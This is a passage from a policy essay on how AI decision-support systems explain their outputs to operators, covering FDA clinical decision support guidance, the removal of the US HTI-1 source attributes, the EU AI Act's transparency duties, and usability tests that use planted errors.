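| Do these earnings belong to this claimant? | Clicking on the figure opens the employer's report | In a test, at least 80% of officers notice a report about someone else |
| What did the search miss? | A line above the summary lists files that failed to open | In 100 test cases, the line lists every such file |

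An office can buy the capability without meeting the operator's need, for example if the employer's report opens as a scan too faint to read. A developer can also satisfy a poorly written requirement, such as "provide an explanation", with a sentence that doesn't help the operator.

### What operators say they need

The German Aerospace Center is developing AI assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers, and its researchers began with the published literature. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, reviewed 48 articles in depth. (Their abstract says they selected these from 236, but their method section describes 521 records, of which they assessed 109 in detail.)

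They found that developers want to know how a model works internally, while people who use its results want to know why it produced them and often want to see the raw data. Controllers, doctors and other experts mostly want explanations in the terms of their profession. A doctor, for instance, wants to know how relevant a result is to different groups of patients. Most techniques for explaining individual results give far more detail than such users need.

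Several of the needs call for data queries. Users wanted to know where data came from and how good it was on six dimensions: completeness, uniqueness, timeliness, validity, accuracy and consistency. In the benefits office, a missing September report is a completeness problem, a duplicate record is a uniqueness problem, and last year's address is a timeliness problem. Criminal investigators in one reviewed study also wanted to understand the system's constraints, which is close to asking what it cannot search.

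Theis and colleagues also looked at what makes people accept an AI system, which isn't always what helps them judge its results. People accept a system more readily if they know that colleagues or experts trust it, but this doesn't help an officer judge whether the March flag is right. Error margins and known limitations are more useful because they can raise acceptance and also help the officer decide when to check.

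A literature review can find only the needs that earlier researchers looked for. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries, for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined a busy period in which an AI system detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The researchers then described 11 goals a controller might have and asked whether each would call for an explanation.

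| What the controller is doing | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI system's solution | 6 of 8 |
| Finding out why it treated two similar conflicts differently | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with its advice | 4 of 8 |
| Agreeing with its advice | 1 of 8, and only on demand |

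When the controllers ranked the goals by importance, safety usually came first, and reports and supervisors came last, though the differences were not statistically significant. They wanted explanations most for the work they ranked lowest. A designer who only counted requests for explanations might build a good tool for writing reports and neglect the live screen.

The controllers who agreed with the advice had already assessed the traffic themselves, so they had some reason to skip the explanation. But if they and the system had made the same mistake, nothing would prompt them to look for it. Five of the eight also thought explanations were unnecessary when they doubted the system. One said that distrust would make any explanation hard to believe.

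During live work, the controllers wanted quick explanations, for example from a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. One said keywords would be enough. The controllers also wanted to be able to switch explanations off. For reviews after the event, they preferred more detail, shown alongside a replay of the radar picture.

In the interviews, eight people imagined a system, which cannot show what most controllers would need from a real one. None of the 11 goals was to check the data behind the advice, such as whether an aircraft's recorded position was correct, so the interviews provide little evidence about data queries.

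Baber, McCormick and Apperley's 2021 report for CREST, *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, starts from a theory that explanation is largely a process in which two parties align their knowledge and experience. The parties have to agree on which features of a situation are relevant. A "belief" then gives a reason why those features occur together, and a "policy" justifies the belief and connects it to action.

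Suppose a system and an analyst both detect that lorries visit a warehouse every night. The system treats this as a sign of smuggling, but the analyst knows the building houses a bakery. The analyst needs to see the system's interpretation and be able to record a different one. A list of influential features would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what the visits mean. CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves* adds that explanations should account for the consequences of a decision as well as the algorithm and data.

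This account helps identify what an explanation has to do, but it does not show how often analysts need each part. Direct evidence from analysts is also limited. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021) drew on interviews with six people in defence intelligence.

### When clinical software escapes device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, and it must offer recommendations to a health care professional. Finally, it must be intended to let that person independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

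The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance is not binding, and developers can satisfy the law in other ways. Software that fails the fourth criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device and comes under the FDA's oversight. To meet that criterion, the FDA recommends giving clinicians:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
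- the medical information it needs, why this is relevant, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- a plain-language summary of the method, such as a statistical model or an expert panel
- a description of the data behind the method, so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their own patients
- the results of validation studies, including any groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable
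- relevant facts about the patient and anything that is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values

The last item belongs in the software's output, but the others can go in the product's labelling. No item requires the software to answer a clinician's follow-up questions.

The output should show which inputs are missing because these differ from patient to patient. A clinician cannot learn from a manual that a particular patient's kidney test is missing and that the software has assumed a normal result.

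The FDA gives examples of software that would pass or fail. One product suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease, based on their age and how many steps they walk. It passes partly because it discloses limitations such as days with no step count. Another product suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases and the clinician has plenty of time, because it does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the validation data was independent of the development data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A product that ranks treatments for depression fails because clinicians cannot open the full studies behind it or see which studies best match the patient.

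Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption from device regulation, however much information it displays. The FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when someone has to act quickly. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. This is sensible because the exemption relies on the clinician to catch mistakes. If the clinician has no time to do that, somebody should examine the software before it reaches the hospital.

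The line between urgent and non-urgent decisions is less clear. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a product that estimates the risk of future heart problems from familiar data such as blood pressure and smoking. The agency would regulate the same product if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved the urgency test from the third criterion to the fourth but did not settle which decisions are "time critical".

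Operators who have the time and information to check a system's output may still not check it properly, as the life-support experiments showed. Under the FDA's interpretation, a product can qualify by making review possible, even if clinicians do not usually notice its errors.

### The source attributes and their removal

Another US rule, HTI-1, covered predictive tools in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for record systems, finalised the rule in late 2023. It required developers of certified systems to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes these as standard categories of information about how developers had built, validated and maintained the tool.

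The attributes included the tool's intended use, unsuitable uses, training data, fairness tests, external validation, performance and maintenance schedule. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the tool's funding source and its use of demographic data. Developers had until the end of 2024 to provide the information in plain language, either on the screen, through further clicks or through a link.

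The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. The attributes described a tool in general, so a doctor could learn from them that the training data included few patients over 80, but not which test had raised one patient's score or whether that test was out of date.

In December 2025, about a year after the deadline, ONC proposed removing the attributes as part of HTI-5, a larger deregulatory rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. According to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

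The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged (TechTarget, *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*). Hospitals and clinicians also objected that without standard disclosures, they would have to do more of the vetting of AI tools themselves (The Legal 500, *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched*, 2026).

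This objection suggests a reason few clinicians opened the attributes. A hospital committee can read them once when choosing a tool, and hundreds of clinicians can then use the tool without reading them. In that case, low use at the bedside is weak evidence that the information is useless. The original rule also allowed for limited readership. Healthcare Dive described it as giving access to a limited set of identified users.

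ONC has a reasonable answer, because it had promised more than a purchasing aid. On its page for the *HTI-1 Final Rule*, it said clinical users could consult the attributes to assess the algorithms behind their decisions. If few did so, the rule fell short of that aim. However, the evidence about engagement came from developers, who bore the cost of compliance. Data on how often hospitals had rejected or corrected a poor tool because of the attributes would be more informative.

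ONC published the final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December and removes all source attribute requirements, along with a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. According to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), many of the removed capabilities will probably depend on such agreements. ONC has said it may revisit AI oversight in later rules.

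### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers operators in many more fields. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. An EU benefits office that used one would be a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation or person using an AI system in their work.

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Where appropriate, they must include specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training data. Developers must also explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret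 the system's logs. Developers give this information to the office, which still has to pass it on to the officers.

Article 14 deals with human oversight and comes closest to requiring query functions. Developers must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and detect anomalies
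- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely

The article does not specify which functions would achieve this. An office could not tell from the text whether a link to the employer's report is enough or whether officers must be able to rerun a flag with different earnings. Technical standards are supposed to provide more detail.

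Article 86 gives rights to the people affected rather than to operators. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including benefits. People can ask the deployer for an explanation if a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. With some exceptions, the deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision clearly and meaningfully. This also gives the office a reason to provide query functions, because an officer who can't question a flag will struggle to explain it to the claimant.

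These high-risk duties are not yet in force. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but amendments in July 2026 postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is now 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a separate chapter but relies on the same high-risk categories, so it may also have little practical effect before December 2027.

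The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security, so it does not cover the systems many intelligence analysts use. Air traffic controllers depend more on aviation rules. According to Fennedy and colleagues, the EU's aviation safety agency defines explainability to include giving people reliable and relevant information at the right time and level of detail. The timing part of this definition fits what the controllers said they needed.

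### Which queries the rules reach

| Rule | Reasoning queries | Data queries | Presentation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | The general method and how it applied to the patient | The inputs, missing values and development data | Partly, such as the basis for a ranking |
| US source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | How the tool works in general, but not one result | The training data, but not the patient's records | Not covered |
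| EU Article 13 | How to interpret the output and, where applicable, information that helps explain it | Input specifications and, where appropriate, the training data | Only through general information on limitations |
| EU Article 14 | Correct interpretation of the output | Anomalies, without specific mention of source records | Not mentioned |
| EU Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Only where a record is a main element | Not mentioned |

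Presentation queries get the least attention. The FDA's advice on missing inputs comes closest to addressing them, but following it would not necessarily reveal that a search had skipped an archive or that a letter had ranked too low to be included in the summary. A rule about interpreting the output also does little to help the users Holland Michel describes, who see only one recommendation at the end of many hidden steps.

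Most of the rules also concern information that the developer writes in advance. That information helps with questions everyone asks about a tool, but an officer who wants to know where one earnings figure came from needs an answer from the system's own records.

### Arguments over mandatory query functions

The main argument for a mandate is that the people who choose a system often do not suffer from its errors. A wrong demand for money mostly harms the claimant, and the officer may have had no say in which software the office bought. A manager comparing prices may not notice that one product lacks provenance until something goes wrong.

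By then, it may be too late to add record-keeping. A developer can redesign a screen next year, but nobody can reconstruct a version of the employment register that the system overwrote in March. The case for requiring records is therefore stronger than the case for requiring any particular button or chart.

Operators have limited attention, and the FDA advises developers to put the most relevant information first and make further detail available as appropriate. Requiring a system to answer questions on demand suits busy operators better than requiring it to display everything, but it would not make every kind of explanation safe. In the loan experiment, every way of questioning the model made people more likely to abandon a correct answer. Regulators should therefore seek evidence that a reasoning explanation helps before making it compulsory. Showing an officer the date of birth on an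 employer's report is probably less risky, because it gives the officer evidence instead of an argument for the model's answer.

**Secrecy.** Many commenters on the HTI-1 rule worried about exposing trade secrets. Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* reports that ONC stressed the importance of transparency and saw no new risks to proprietary information. That seems reasonable for a general description of training data, which would not let a competitor copy the model. Unlimited what-if queries reveal more, because someone who tried hundreds of earnings figures might find that flags disappear below £1,215 and tell claimants how to stay under the limit. An office could allow a few reruns per case, log them and investigate unusual patterns, while still showing where each figure came from.

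A data query can expose other people's private records. When the system has confused two people with the same name, an officer needs to know that their dates of birth differ but not how much the other person earns, so the interface can show the mismatch and hide the salary.

Totals can reveal individual records too. Suppose a manager asks for the combined monthly earnings of five workers at a small firm and gets £6,300. The manager then leaves one worker out and gets £5,100, which reveals that the missing worker earned £1,200. The system can refuse totals for very small groups, but it also has to check for large groups that differ by one person. These controls would fit naturally in the governance component of X-SYS.

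Query functions cost money to build and take up operators' time. If officers spent two minutes questioning each of the 8,000 weekly flags, that would take about 267 hours, or the work of seven full-time officers. If undoing a wrong demand for repayment takes staff two hours, the queries would save as much staff time as they take if they prevented 134 wrong demands a week, or about one for every 60 flags. This estimate leaves out the cost of the software, but also the harm that wrong demands do to claimants.

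The US government estimates that HTI-5 will save more than $1.5 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and does not isolate the cost of the source attributes. The Legal 500 reports that ONC's analysis assumes developers will invest the savings in new technology instead of directly reducing costs for customers such as hospitals.

A narrow mandate would avoid many of these problems. It could require a system to keep the inputs and versions behind each result, show the source and date of important records, and list what it could not open or did not search. Operators in almost any field would need this information. Regulators could then leave the choice of charts, chatbots and attribution methods to developers, who would have to show that the interface works.

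### Testing with planted errors

A usability test with planted errors would give inspectors and developers a way to measure whether a system is "understandable", which they could otherwise argue about indefinitely. Testers put known mistakes into realistic cases, ask operators to work through the cases as usual, and count how many mistakes the operators catch.

Current US rules make little use of such tests. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. ONC's certification programme required developers to test the safety of a finished design with users and report the results, but according to The National Law Review, HTI-5 replaces this with a developer's attestation of compliance.

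For the benefits system, a regulator could recruit 50 officers who have not seen the cases. Each would handle 24 cases at the normal pace of eight a day. Three of the cases would contain a planted error, one for each type of query.

| Planted error | Query that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The agent's reasons refer to 12 monthly reports, but it opened only three | Reasoning: which reports did the system compare? |
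| The earnings belong to someone else with the same name | Data: whose report is this? |
| The summary omits a letter in which the claimant declared the earnings | Presentation: what is in the file but not in the summary? |

Suppose the regulator wants to be confident that officers catch more than 80% of each type of error. If the true rate were 80%, the chance that all 14 officers tested would catch the error would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%. A perfect score from 14 officers is therefore good evidence that the true rate is higher. If more officers are tested, the regulator can allow some misses and still have less than a 5% chance of passing an interface whose true rate is 80% or lower.

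| Officers tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 70% |
| 50 | 5 | 96% |

The larger test is much fairer to developers, because an interface that helped officers catch 95% of errors would fail the smallest test about half the time. The regulator should score each type of error separately, because excellent results on wrong records could otherwise hide poor results on omissions.

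The test must count the errors officers catch and also limit how many correct flags they reject, since an officer who rejected every flag would catch every error. A second group should work through the same cases without the query functions. If 46 of 50 officers with the functions notice that the earnings belong to the wrong person, and 45 notice without them, the functions have made little difference. If only 20 notice without them, the functions have clearly helped.

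Developers should not know the planted errors in advance, or they might highlight only those. The regulator could keep a confidential collection of cases, draw new ones for each test and add mistakes that officers find in real work.

Even a careful test will probably overestimate how well officers perform at work, because people tend to pay more attention when they know they are being tested. Errors may also be more common in the test than at work. If a real system made one mistake in 1,000 cases, testers would need about 50,000 cases to observe 50 mistakes, which would take one officer 6,250 days at eight cases a day. The test is therefore better at showing that an interface prevents people from finding errors than at predicting how often they will find them.

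The testers would need a different test for persistent errors. They could put an old address in a copy of the register, have an officer report it, and run the system on the following month's payments. The system would pass if the correction reached the maintainer, the disputed entry carried a warning in the meantime, and the same wrong flag did not return after the maintainer accepted the correction.
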